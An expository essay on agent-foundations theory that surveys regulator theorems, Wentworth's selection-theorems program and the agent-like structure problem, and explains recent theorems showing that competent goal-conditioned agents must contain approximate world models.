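The observer first decides which states are good. Let *m* be the agent's internal state and *s* the state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set *V* of good combinations (*m*, *s*) that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. It is enough for regulation to succeed from one starting point. When the agent is in state *m*, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with *m* in *V*:

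*B*(*m*) = {*s* : (*m*, *s*) is in *V*}

These beliefs specify which environment states are possible, without assigning them probabilities. They must also change consistently. After the agent acts and gets a new sensor reading, its new belief must include every state that matches the reading and that the action could have produced from a state the agent previously considered possible. The new belief may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting some information.

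For example, a thermostat might control a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 20, so the temperature cycles between 19 and 21. If these temperatures are good, *V* contains four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 20 and off at 21. When the heater is on, the observer therefore says the thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. After another step of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21. If the sensor shows 20, the heater stays on and the belief is still "19 or 20". If it shows 21, the heater goes off and the belief becomes "20 or 21". In both cases, the belief is consistent with the reading.

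The general proof works the same way. If a combination is in *V*, the next one is too, so the next state of the environment is always among those the agent then considers possible. Conversely, if beliefs defined this way always update consistently, the system never leaves *V*.

The observer's choices affect which beliefs the agent has. Someone who considers 18 to 22 degrees acceptable can choose a larger *V*, in which the same thermostat believes only that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees when the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues accept this. On their view, the observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. But they add that these choices aren't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. They suggest one might reduce the observer's role by scoring interpretations numerically,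 or by defining an organism's good states as those in which it continues to exist.

The thermostat's model is slightly less trivial than the doorstop's, since the thermostat has two beliefs instead of one. The proof also shows that the theorem needs so few assumptions because the beliefs are just another way of writing down the set *V*. Attributing them to the agent therefore adds nothing to the fact that it stays in good states. They are an as-if representation, like the utility function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

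Baltieri and colleagues connected this approach to the internal model principle by proving that whenever a controller has a model in that principle's sense, an observer can also interpret it as updating beliefs. But these beliefs change only as the controller predicts what will happen next, and its observations never affect them. For instance, an observer can interpret an integrator that is on target as continuing to expect the same draught without checking it.

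### The cost of each repair

The results require different things of a regulator:

| Result | Objective | How well it must do | Main further assumptions | What the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwood | Low entropy | Optimally | No unnecessary variation | Behaviour (as-if) |
| Wentworth's main theorem | High expected utility | Optimally | Smallest sufficient memory, varied decisions | Contents of memory (structural) |
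| Touchette and Lloyd | Low entropy | Better than any blind regulator | None about memory | Information carried by the response |
| Francis and Wonham | Zero error | Perfectly, despite small changes | Linear system | Controller's dynamics (structural) |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in good states | Without fail from some starting point | No randomness | Attributed beliefs (as-if) |
| Ruffini | Simple output | Better than no regulator | Shorter programs are likelier | Information shared with the world |

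The two structural results require optimal or perfect performance, which real systems rarely achieve. Among these results, only Wentworth's uses a limit on memory, and that limit excludes some lookup tables. A table with a row for every possible history needs the whole history as input, and storing it usually takes more memory than necessary. The limit still allows a table with a row for each combination of posterior and decision problem.

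Wentworth's argument also gives a reason to expect an *E. coli* cell to have some memory. To tell whether the sugar concentration is rising, the cell has to compare the present concentration with an earlier one. For any two different possible earlier concentrations, some present concentration lies between them. At that present concentration, the cell should keep running if the earlier one was lower and tumble if it was higher, so a cell that always chose correctly would have to store a different value for each. Real cells sometimes choose wrongly, so their memory can be coarser, but the theorem doesn't determine how much coarser.

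## The search for selection theorems

Each regulator theorem begins with a definition of good regulation or of a model, and most disputes about the theorems concern those definitions. In 2021 Wentworth proposed that researchers instead start by proving what structure a system will have if some process selects it for performance, then use the results to help work out what an agent is.

### Three questions about an agent

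Programmers describe a function by its type signature, the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. A function that adds one to a number and a function that doubles it have the same type signature, since both turn a number into a number. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth asks for the type signature of an agent and divides the problem into three questions:

- Representation: what are the agent's main components, and what kind of mathematical object represents each? A goal might be a utility function, for example, or several utility functions.
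- Interfaces: what passes between the components, and between them and the environment?
- Embedding: how does this abstract description relate to the physical system, such as a brain or a computer?

A selection theorem establishes a property of the agents that selection will favour in a broad class of environments. It may cover only one component of those agents, and it need not mention selection. A theorem about the best designs also counts if we have reason to think that selection finds them.

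*Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 summary of the program, illustrates the idea with prototypes of a cleaning robot. The first prefers a polished floor until the floor is polished, then prefers it unpolished, so it applies and removes polish forever. It also treats whatever its camera shows as its surroundings, so a photograph of another room makes it behave as if it were there. The second ranks rooms consistently and remembers where it is. A third outputs sentences such as "pick up mop" instead of motor commands, so it doesn't move. A designer who keeps the better prototypes will end up with robots built like the second. The best design depends on the environment. A world model made only of pixels fails in a house but works in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs to know.

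Wentworth reads the coherence theorems as answers to his three questions. The representation is a utility function and a probability distribution, both of which apply to the outcomes of bets. The agent takes in observations and outputs actions. The answer about embedding is limited, because the theorems relate the utility function to the physical system only through the system's behaviour.

Wentworth doesn't think these theorems give the right answers for real agents. They assume that the agent can bet on every outcome it cares about, but AI researchers routinely define utility over entire states of the world, which nobody can bet on. Human goals also seem to concern things as people's own world models represent them. For example, someone who wants her friend to be happy has no direct way to settle a bet on it. The theorems also need something like money. *Understanding Selection Theorems*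 notes that reproductive fitness is a useful label but not a basic physical quantity, and that a better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Many coherence theorems also ignore an agent's internal state, which led Wentworth to his committees of subagents.

In the comments, he gave an example of the kind of argument he hopes better theorems will support: if evolution selects for undominated strategies, and undominated strategies maximize expected utility, then humans should maximize expected utility. Humans don't, and he attributes the false conclusion to the theorems' implicit assumptions, not to the form of the argument.

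A different answer, from the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, is the signature

(*A* → *B*) → *A*,

where *A* is the set of actions and *B* the set of outcomes. The part in brackets is a model of which outcome each action leads to, and the agent is a function that takes this model and returns an action. Wentworth considers this the right basic form, though it leaves open what the actions and outcomes are. It fits a commuter who walks after learning that the bus is cancelled. It doesn't fit a thermostat, which goes on switching at the same temperatures when someone replaces its heater with an air conditioner.

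### The Kelly criterion

Coherence theorems typically show that some strategies are worse than others, but it takes a further assumption to conclude that selection will remove the worse ones. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, is instead about which strategies win.

Suppose a trader bets repeatedly on a coin, wins 60 percent of the time, and gains or loses whatever she stakes. If she always stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth, each win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. Over a long run she wins about 60 percent of the rounds, so the logarithm of her wealth grows each round by about

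*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), which is zero when *f* = 0.2. Staking a fifth of her wealth therefore gives the fastest growth. The table shows what becomes of $1, where "typical" means that she wins exactly 60 of 100 rounds:

| Stake | Log growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
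|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 | $51 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | ruin at the first loss | $0 | $83 million |

Staking 40 percent raises her expected wealth by 8 percent a round, twice as much as staking 20 percent, but she will typically lose money. The average is high only because of a few enormous fortunes. If one trader stakes 40 percent and another stakes 20 percent on the same coin tosses, the first is richer after 100 rounds only if they both win at least 66 times, which has a probability of about 13 percent. The probability that the first is richer after 1,000 rounds is below one in a thousand. In the long run, the trader who stakes 20 percent has almost all the wealth.

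The criterion applies to other odds too. Traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. This result is more specific than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which allows any utility function, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone ought to value wealth this way. Edouard Harris, commenting on a later post by Wentworth, suggested that selection also explains why we can infer sensible probabilities from option prices. The traders who set those prices have survived many rounds of selection for higher returns, and the richer ones have more influence.

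The result requires many independent bets, traders who can stake any part of their wealth, and winnings that they reinvest. Other conditions favour other behaviour:

- If every trader stakes exactly $1 a round and never more, gains add up instead of multiplying, and the logarithm has no special role.
- Suppose a million traders each bet on their own coin for ten rounds, half of them always stake everything, and only the richest thousand survive. About 3,000 of the reckless traders will win all ten bets and turn $1 into $1,024. A trader who stakes a fifth can't end up with more than $6.19, so all the survivors will be reckless.
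- Suppose a thousand traders bet on separate coins and share their wealth equally after each round. If they stake everything, their common wealth grows by close to 20 percent a round. Selection between such groups favours much larger stakes.

To know what selection favours, we therefore have to know in some detail how it works. Even then, the criterion supports only an as-if representation, because a trader who stakes a fifth of her wealth out of superstition does as well on this coin as one who calculates the stake using logarithms.

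### Optimal designs and designs that selection can find

The Kelly criterion compares strategies that are already in the market. Evolution and training have to find good designs first, and they may never reach the best one. For example, an organism might have two genes, each with versions 0 and 1. Organisms with genes 00 leave five offspring, those with 01 or 10 leave three, and those with 11 leave ten. If mutations happen one at a time and selection quickly removes the less fit, a population that starts at 00 stays there, because both routes to 11 pass through a worse design. A population that starts at 01 could end up at either 00 or 11, depending on which mutation spreads first.

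For this reason Wentworth expects the most important selection theorems to concern broad and robust optima. An optimum is broad if most small changes to the design do little harm, which gives selection a way to approach it. It is robust if performance doesn't collapse when the environment changes slightly. Selection depends on how designs perform in a limited sample of situations, and the randomness of the sample should favour designs that don't depend on its details.

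Wentworth thinks broad optima will tend to be modular, which means that the system has parts that affect one another only in a few ways. If many genes affect a single organ, and the organ interacts with the rest of the body in only a few ways, there should be many genetic changes that alter the organ internally and leave its function intact. This is plausible, but a second argument that he bases on calculus contains a mistake. Near a peak with two parameters *x* and *y*, suppose the loss of performance is

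*x*² + *y*² + 2*cxy*,

where *c* is between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly the parameters interact. Wentworth measures the width of the peak by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, which here is 4(1 − *c*²). He observes that interaction makes the determinant smaller and concludes that the peak is broadest without it. But a smaller determinant means a broader peak. The designs that lose less than some small amount *ε* fill an area of π*ε*/√(1 − *c*²), which is 2.3 times larger at *c* = 0.9 than at *c* = 0, because a change in one parameter can then compensate for a change in the other. By this measure, interaction makes good designs easier to find.

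The evidence for a link between modularity and robustness is better. Wentworth cited simulations in which modular systems evolved when the goals they had to meet varied in a modular way, though he knew of no general theorem that explained this. The commenter Charlie Steiner suggested that modularity in biology may help organisms to change quickly instead of protecting them from the effects of change. The genes that lay out an animal's body allow a small mutation to produce a large but useful change, such as an entire extra segment.

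Wentworth takes another argument, which links robustness to agency itself, from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others. Suppose a designer selects delivery robots for use in thousands of cities, and each robot receives a map only on arrival. A robot that searches the map for a route can do well in every city, whereas a robot with a fixed route would need one that suits them all. Selection should therefore favour systems that do their own searching when the best action varies widely and depends on information that arrives late. Wentworth's own regulator theorem captures part of this argument but doesn't include a selection process. He considered a full proof a promising direction for research.

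The reviewer DragonGod, who called the program the most promising of its kind, compared selection theorems with results about the speed of algorithms. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orders. Each comparison of two items has two possible answers, so an algorithm that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case. For five items, which have 120 possible orders, that means at least seven comparisons. This bound holds for every such algorithm on every computer, and DragonGod hopes to prove equally general results about what emerges in the limit of strong selection, where intermediate details no longer matter. But the sorting bound holds even for short lists, while a theorem about the limit of selection might not be even approximately true of anything that evolution or training has produced.

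### Whether "agent" is the right category

In a comment under the proposal, Hubinger pointed to an article in which he and a co-author had classified the possible type signatures of goals, without proving any selection theorems. Wentworth replied that they had explained the idea much better than his own "rather half-baked sketch" had.

Steiner was more doubtful. He asked what prevents someone from describing a person's beliefs as propositions on one occasion and as probabilities on another, depending on what the description is for. Wentworth answered that a description has to suit the system. Suppose a model predicts that a visitor will arrive at either 9 a.m. or 5 p.m., with equal probability. The expected arrival time is 1 p.m., but giving only that time would be misleading, because the model predicts that the visitor won't arrive then. The example shows that some descriptions are bad,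 which is compatible with Steiner's view that several could be good.

Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence alone doesn't imply goals, thought a selection theorem could tell us something about how AI systems will behave if its other assumptions are likely to hold. One example of such an assumption is that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. But he was more enthusiastic about studying particular ways people might develop advanced AI.

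DragonGod questioned the word "agent". Coherence theorems assume preferences that are complete, don't change over time and don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation. Neither humans nor financial markets fit that description, although markets are hard to exploit. DragonGod worried that a search for the type signature of agents would make the same mistake by assuming from the start that the systems worth studying are agents. Large language models that have only learned to predict text, for example, are powerful but don't match the traditional picture of an agent. We could describe a calculator as an agent, but this wouldn't help us predict what it will do.

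DragonGod therefore proposed theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything that an optimization process produces. Some would derive an artifact's properties from what the process selects for, and others would work backwards from an artifact to the objectives that produced it. DragonGod may be right that "agent" groups together things with little in common, as the old concept of fish did before zoologists replaced it. But "artifact" may be too broad to be fruitful. DragonGod's examples include the human brain, a sorting algorithm and 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 that Newton's method produces. A theorem that covers all of these is unlikely to imply much about goals or world models.

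### The agent-like structure problem

In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers now call the agent-like structure problem. *Behavior versus structure* explains why the problem matters for prediction. Good behaviour on some inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others, but a system with a world model and a planner should be able to deal with new situations if its world model is still accurate there.

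A giant lookup table, such as the one that copies the chess program's moves, is the obvious counterexample. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives a smaller one, a table of 10,000 products that replaces a multiplication algorithm for numbers up to 100. Garrabrant didn't accept that this refutes the idea, because perhaps nobody could produce such a table without an agent-like system to fill it in. His longer version of the conjecture allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. This version accounts for the table, but it no longer implies that the system itself has an agent-like architecture. A wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus might satisfy it because evolution did the searching, and we would learn nothing about the wasp's internal structure.

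Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, offered $5,000 in 2022 for a proof of a stricter version, in which the structure has to be in the system itself. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, explained what would count. The premise is that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system very probably contains two parts:

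- a search process, which takes in any of a broad range of problems and returns a plan that solves it;
- a world model, which takes in observations and which the search process can consult.

Each part must be a real module, meaning that all the information passing between it and the rest of the system, apart from random noise, goes through these inputs and outputs. Proofs of behavioural equivalence do not count, which excludes the standard coherence theorems and Conant and Ashby's theorem. Wentworth allowed a proof to use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but required a disproof to work in all of them.

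Alex Flint, a commenter, offered two counterexamples. A virus can make people all over the world cough, and a computer running an automated exploit can take over thousands of others, yet he argued that neither has a world model. Another commenter replied that neither steers the world robustly, since immune systems adapt and engineers repair the flaw. Thane Ruthenis suggested that the conjecture is about systems that can overcome arbitrary opposition. An ordinary thermostat would not qualify, but one that could keep a room warm while a hostile civilization tried to cool it would. This restriction makes the conclusion more plausible, but the conjecture then applies to far fewer systems. It excludes an *E. coli* cell, for example, which can find sugar but not when someone is determined to stop it.

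Flint's more serious challenge concerns systems that perform equally well but have different structures. Take an agent that first works out what the world is like and then improves its plan step by step. One can build another system that repeats the following:

1. Sample several possible world models.
2. Score each by how well it fits the observations.
3. Change the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with better scores.

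Flint argued that this should converge on the same plan, although nothing in the computer's memory ever represents the system's overall beliefs about the world. The system arguably does model the world, since it samples and scores models, but its modelling and planning are not separate modules, so it lacks the structure Wentworth wants to derive.

The second system generally needs more computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two tasks. To show how efficiency might lead to this separation, he described a factory that deploys simple robots each day and copies the ones that collect the most of some resource. It would be hard to locate a world model or a planner there. To improve faster, the factory could train a predictor on videos of past robots and search for designs that the predictor rates highly. Then the predictor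 is clearly a world model and the search is planning.

### Adding a limit on size

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes an attempt by Alex Altair and a team of six, who worked on the problem for a few hours a week in early 2024. In their setting, a policy and an environment exchange signals. At each step the policy receives one bit, updates its memory and returns one bit. The argument they hope to make precise has four steps:

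1. Run every policy in a wide range of environments for *t* steps.
2. Keep the policies whose performance falls short of the ideal by no more than *δ*.
3. Of these, keep the policies that someone can describe in at most *n* bits.
4. Show that every policy *π* that remains has a high degree of agent structure, struct(*π*), on a scale from 0 to 1.

The desired theorem would supply a function *ε* such that

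struct(*π*) ≥ 1 − *ε*(*t*, *δ*, *n*),

where *ε* approaches zero as the policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. Someone who knew the size of a neural network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must have.

The third step is meant to exclude lookup tables. Suppose *n* is a million bits, and a table stores one output bit for every possible sequence of inputs. A table that covers the first 18 steps needs 524,286 bits, but one that covers 19 needs 1,048,574, which is over the limit. A short program can stay under the limit however many steps it covers. But *n* must still be large enough to allow at least one true agent. Altair suggests that testing the policies in more environments could exclude tables instead, because a finite table will eventually have no row for an input.

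A size limit doesn't exclude every system that lacks agent structure. The wall-following rule for mazes is very short, so the environments must be varied enough that rules like it fail. Flint's mixed system can also be short. It would have to be slow, but the formalism doesn't limit running time.

Altair acknowledges that this is "still not a conjecture", because the team hadn't defined most of its terms. The hardest to define is probably struct(*π*). Garrabrant had pointed out that one could make the claim trivially true by defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. A useful theorem needs a definition of structure that doesn't already refer to performance. The team also listed more modest goals, such as proving that any policy that does better than average has at least some agent structure.

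### Results since 2021

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* now proves one piece of the argument, that a large enough table takes a longer program than direct calculation. Extending the multiplication table from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of products from 10,000 to a million, while the algorithm stays about the same length. Harwood described the result as not particularly surprising. A commenter objected that there is a spectrum between tables and calculation, since a program might simplify its input and then look up the answer. Harwood agreed, but replied that a table is still structurally different because one can point to a row that explicitly pairs an input with an output. The proof excludes large tables but does not show that the remaining programs are agents.

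The main problem was still open in 2025, when *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, called it "a pre-formal conjecture". Dovetail would also welcome a disproof, because any systems that perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being structured like agents might be safer to build.

The wider program produced little at first. By the end of 2023, dozens of later posts had linked to *Selection Theorems*, but many of them were overviews of the field, contest announcements and research plans. Some new results did appear, including one that Linda Linsefors mentioned in a comment on the proposal. She and three colleagues had studied learning algorithms in environments that respond to an agent's probabilities of choosing each action as well as to the action it takes, and had proved some facts about how the algorithms behave. Wentworth agreed that this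 was a selection theorem. His own work turned to a related question. In AXRP's *15* (2022), a podcast interview, he described a plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, which are roughly the concepts that many different minds would find useful for summarizing the world.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. One, Vika, called the program among the most useful directions in the foundations of AI alignment, because it applies directly to machine learning. Kwa, who had offered the bounty, still valued the proposal about two years after it appeared. He had concluded from it that any argument about coherence should reduce to an argument about selection. But he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

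His assessment predates most of the stronger results. Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers proved theorems that derive a world model from an agent's competence at varied tasks. These theorems address one component of the structure Wentworth wanted to derive, but leave open whether a competent system must also contain a separate search process or a representation of its goals.

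## Theorems that derive a world model from competence

The central claim of the recent theorems about world models is that if a system does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of tasks, an observer can work out from its choices roughly how its environment behaves.

### Competence when the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. It measures performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance, and proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model specifies what affects what, and therefore what would happen if someone intervened.

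For example, a low barometer reading is a good sign of rain, so a woman who takes an umbrella whenever the needle is low will usually stay dry. Suppose she knows that a child has pushed the needle down. To keep choosing well, she must know that air pressure moves the needle and that the needle doesn't affect the weather. Like her, the agent in the theorem knows which alteration has occurred.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. They conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, in a room where a lamp and a fan always go on and off together, an agent pursuing any goal needs to know only how likely each combination of on and off is after each action. Which device's circuit powers the other matters only if the environment changes,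 such as when someone cuts a wire.

### The agent, its goals and its regret

The environment in the 2025 theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s′* with a fixed probability, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, so that the agent must achieve one and then the next, or as alternatives, so that achieving either is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine, which takes a series of actions that must each succeed, or finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

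The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that maps a stated goal and the history so far to an action. It never chooses at random. It doesn't have to be optimal, but for every goal of depth *n* or less, it must satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − *δ*) × P(the best policy achieves it).

If *δ* is 0.2 and the best policy would repair the machine or find an engineer 90 percent of the time, the robot must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, so its preferences need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

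Here, a world model is an estimate of all the probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), with a limit on the error. This definition is much more demanding than the one in the good regulator theorem, where a constant response can count as a model. The estimate covers actions the agent rarely takes, and one can use it to simulate the environment and plan for new goals.

### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

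The proof is a method for extracting the probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and an observer who doesn't know this wants to find out. The observer picks a number *k* and gives the robot this goal:

- *either* beep, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times,
- *or* flash a light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

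The robot has to commit itself with its first action. After that, it can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so its chance of success depends on which alternative it chose:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Flash |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Beep |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

An optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 7, the median number of openings. The observer subtracts one half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.65. With goals that involve a hundred pushes, the robot switches at *k* = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

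A less competent robot yields a less precise estimate. If *δ* is 0.5, the robot may choose either alternative as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. At *k* = 6 and *k* = 7 it could do either, but at 5 it must flash and at 8 it must beep. The switch therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate is between 0.55 and 0.75.

In general, if *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

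|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, since each push adds two steps and the opening beep or flash adds one. For the robot with *δ* = 0.5, the error is then at most about 0.20.

The limit on the error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that usually fails. If an agent achieves each goal up to depth 20,001 only a hundredth as often as it could (*δ* = 0.99), its choices still reveal a probability of one half to within 0.05. At that depth, the wrong alternative often has almost no chance of success, so even a very lax standard rules it out.

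The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If a different door jams once in a thousand pushes, it will probably not jam at all in a hundred. The best choice at every *k* is then the same as for a door that never jams, and the observer estimates the probability of jamming as zero. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that agents with limited competence need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

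### Agents with one-step goals

The formula gives no useful limit for goals of depth one. This might mean that agents with such goals need no world model, or only that the proof is too weak to recover one. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a second theorem. They proved that even if an agent is optimal for every goal concerning the next state, its policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

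Suppose we have the complete policy of such an agent. It would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effect, since no choice there is better than any other. In that environment, the probability of reaching a given state could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the policy, so we can't use the policy to rule out any value.

The policy does reveal how actions compare. If the robot pushes a door when told to open it at the next step, pushing must be at least as likely to work as pulling. But the policy doesn't show whether pushing works 90 percent of the time or 9 percent, because an agent that looks only one step ahead can choose the best action without knowing how likely it is to work.

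### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then extracted a world model from each agent's choices, using a simpler set of goals than the one in the proof.

With these goals, the robot chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The sticky door has a probability of 0.028 of opening ten times in a row, 0.09 of failing twice in a row, and 0.027 of failing three times in a row. An optimal robot therefore prefers two failures to ten openings, but ten openings to three failures. Solving *p*¹⁰ = (1 − *p*)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.72 for *p*.

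The average error in the extracted probabilities fell with both training and the depth of the goals:

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made little difference for agents with only 500 steps of training, presumably because those agents were wrong about the environment in ways that no questioning could correct. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the method still worked as long as average regret was fairly low.

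However, all of these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, although the extraction method had no access to that model. The experiments therefore show that one can recover a model from an agent that has one, but they don't test the more surprising prediction that agents trained without an explicit model will also contain one.

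### Agents that choose at random

The proof relies on the agent choosing deterministically between the alternatives. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that may choose at random. It wasn't obvious that this would work, since randomness can sometimes replace knowledge. Cifuentes gives the example of testing whether a number is prime, where a well-known randomized test needs only elementary facts about arithmetic, while the efficient deterministic test relies on deeper mathematics.

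The extension requires *δ* to be less than one half. Some such limit is necessary because an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin, whatever *k* is. Exactly one of them will come true if the agent makes all its attempts, so it succeeds half of the time. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this agent meets the standard for *δ* = 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about the door.

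When *δ* is below one half, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large. If *δ* is 0.2 and the better alternative has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent must choose it at least 77.5 percent of the time. If the chance is only 60 percent, the agent needn't choose it even half of the time. An observer who can measure these frequencies again looks for the value of *k* at which the preference changes, but the estimate is less precise. With 100 attempts, *p* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

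Cifuentes also extended the theorem to partially observed environments and reduced the number of goals the agent must be good at. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, but goals that offer only two alternative sequences are enough, and their number grows singly exponentially.

### Average regret as betting

The theorems so far assume a limit on the agent's regret on every goal. Real systems usually do well on average but very badly on some goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed only low average regret and also allowed the agent to make random choices.

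His method is to treat each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the worse side with probability *w*. Its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable, is then

*δ* = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

For example, if the better side wins 75 percent of the time, *m* is 0.25 and the regret is two thirds of *w*. An agent that picks the wrong side 3 percent of the time wins 73.5 percent of its bets instead of 75, a regret of 2 percent. When *m* is close to zero, the bet is nearly a coin toss, so picking the wrong side adds almost no regret.

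To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi counts the values of *k* from 0 to *n* at which the agent bets on "more than *k*", where *n* is now the number of attempts. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a margin *γ* and call a bet clear if *m* is at least *γ*. On clear bets, the average probability of picking the wrong side is at most the regret divided by *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*).
2. The agent could do anything on the unclear bets, but there are few of them. They all concern values of *k* close to the average number of successes, and their share of all the bets is at most about *t*/√*n*, where *t* = √((1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)).
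3. Add the two sources of error. If *δ̄* is the average regret, the average error is at most *t*/√*n* + *δ̄*/*c*, plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

With *γ* = 0.25, *t* is √3 and *c* is 2/3. If the average regret is 0.02 and *n* is 10,000, the average error is at most

1.732/100 + 0.02/(2/3) ≈ 0.017 + 0.030 = 0.047,

ignoring the small term. More attempts would reduce the 0.017 but not the 0.030. An average regret of 2 percent could come from an agent that fails completely on 2 percent of the goals, and its choices on those goals might reveal nothing.

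An average error of 0.047 may be large compared with the probabilities being estimated. The probabilities of all the next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 50 states, the average transition probability is 0.02. A "model" that gives every transition a probability of zero therefore has an average error of only 0.02. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent could act on this model by always betting on "at most *k*" and then moving at random until it had made all its attempts. It would lose only when *k* was below the typical number of successes, so its average regret would be about 2 percent.

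Nayebi's theorem is correct, but it implies much knowledge only when average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting regret on every goal. This rules out the agent that always bets on "at most *k*", because it would fail completely on goals that involve a common transition.

### Counterfactuals and single bets

Nayebi also proved two results about what an agent's choices don't reveal. One concerns counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

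A box has two buttons and a lamp, and each time someone presses a button, the box secretly tosses a fair coin. In one version, the lamp lights on heads whichever button they press. In another, the first button lights the lamp on heads and the second lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are identical. If someone presses the first button and the lamp lights, the coin must have landed heads. Had they pressed the second button instead, the lamp would have lit in the first version but not in the second.

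Perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities therefore doesn't determine the answer. An agent also doesn't need the answer to achieve any of the goals in these theorems, because its success depends only on those probabilities. The exception is an environment where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

The other result applies when the agent doesn't see the full state. Nayebi considers bets on whether a certain series of actions will lead to certain observations. Suppose a hidden coin is already lying heads up with probability *p*, and every future observation will show the same side. The best policy is to bet on heads whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.9. The best choice is also the same in both cases for every other bet of this kind, so even an optimal agent's bets show only that heads is more likely than tails.

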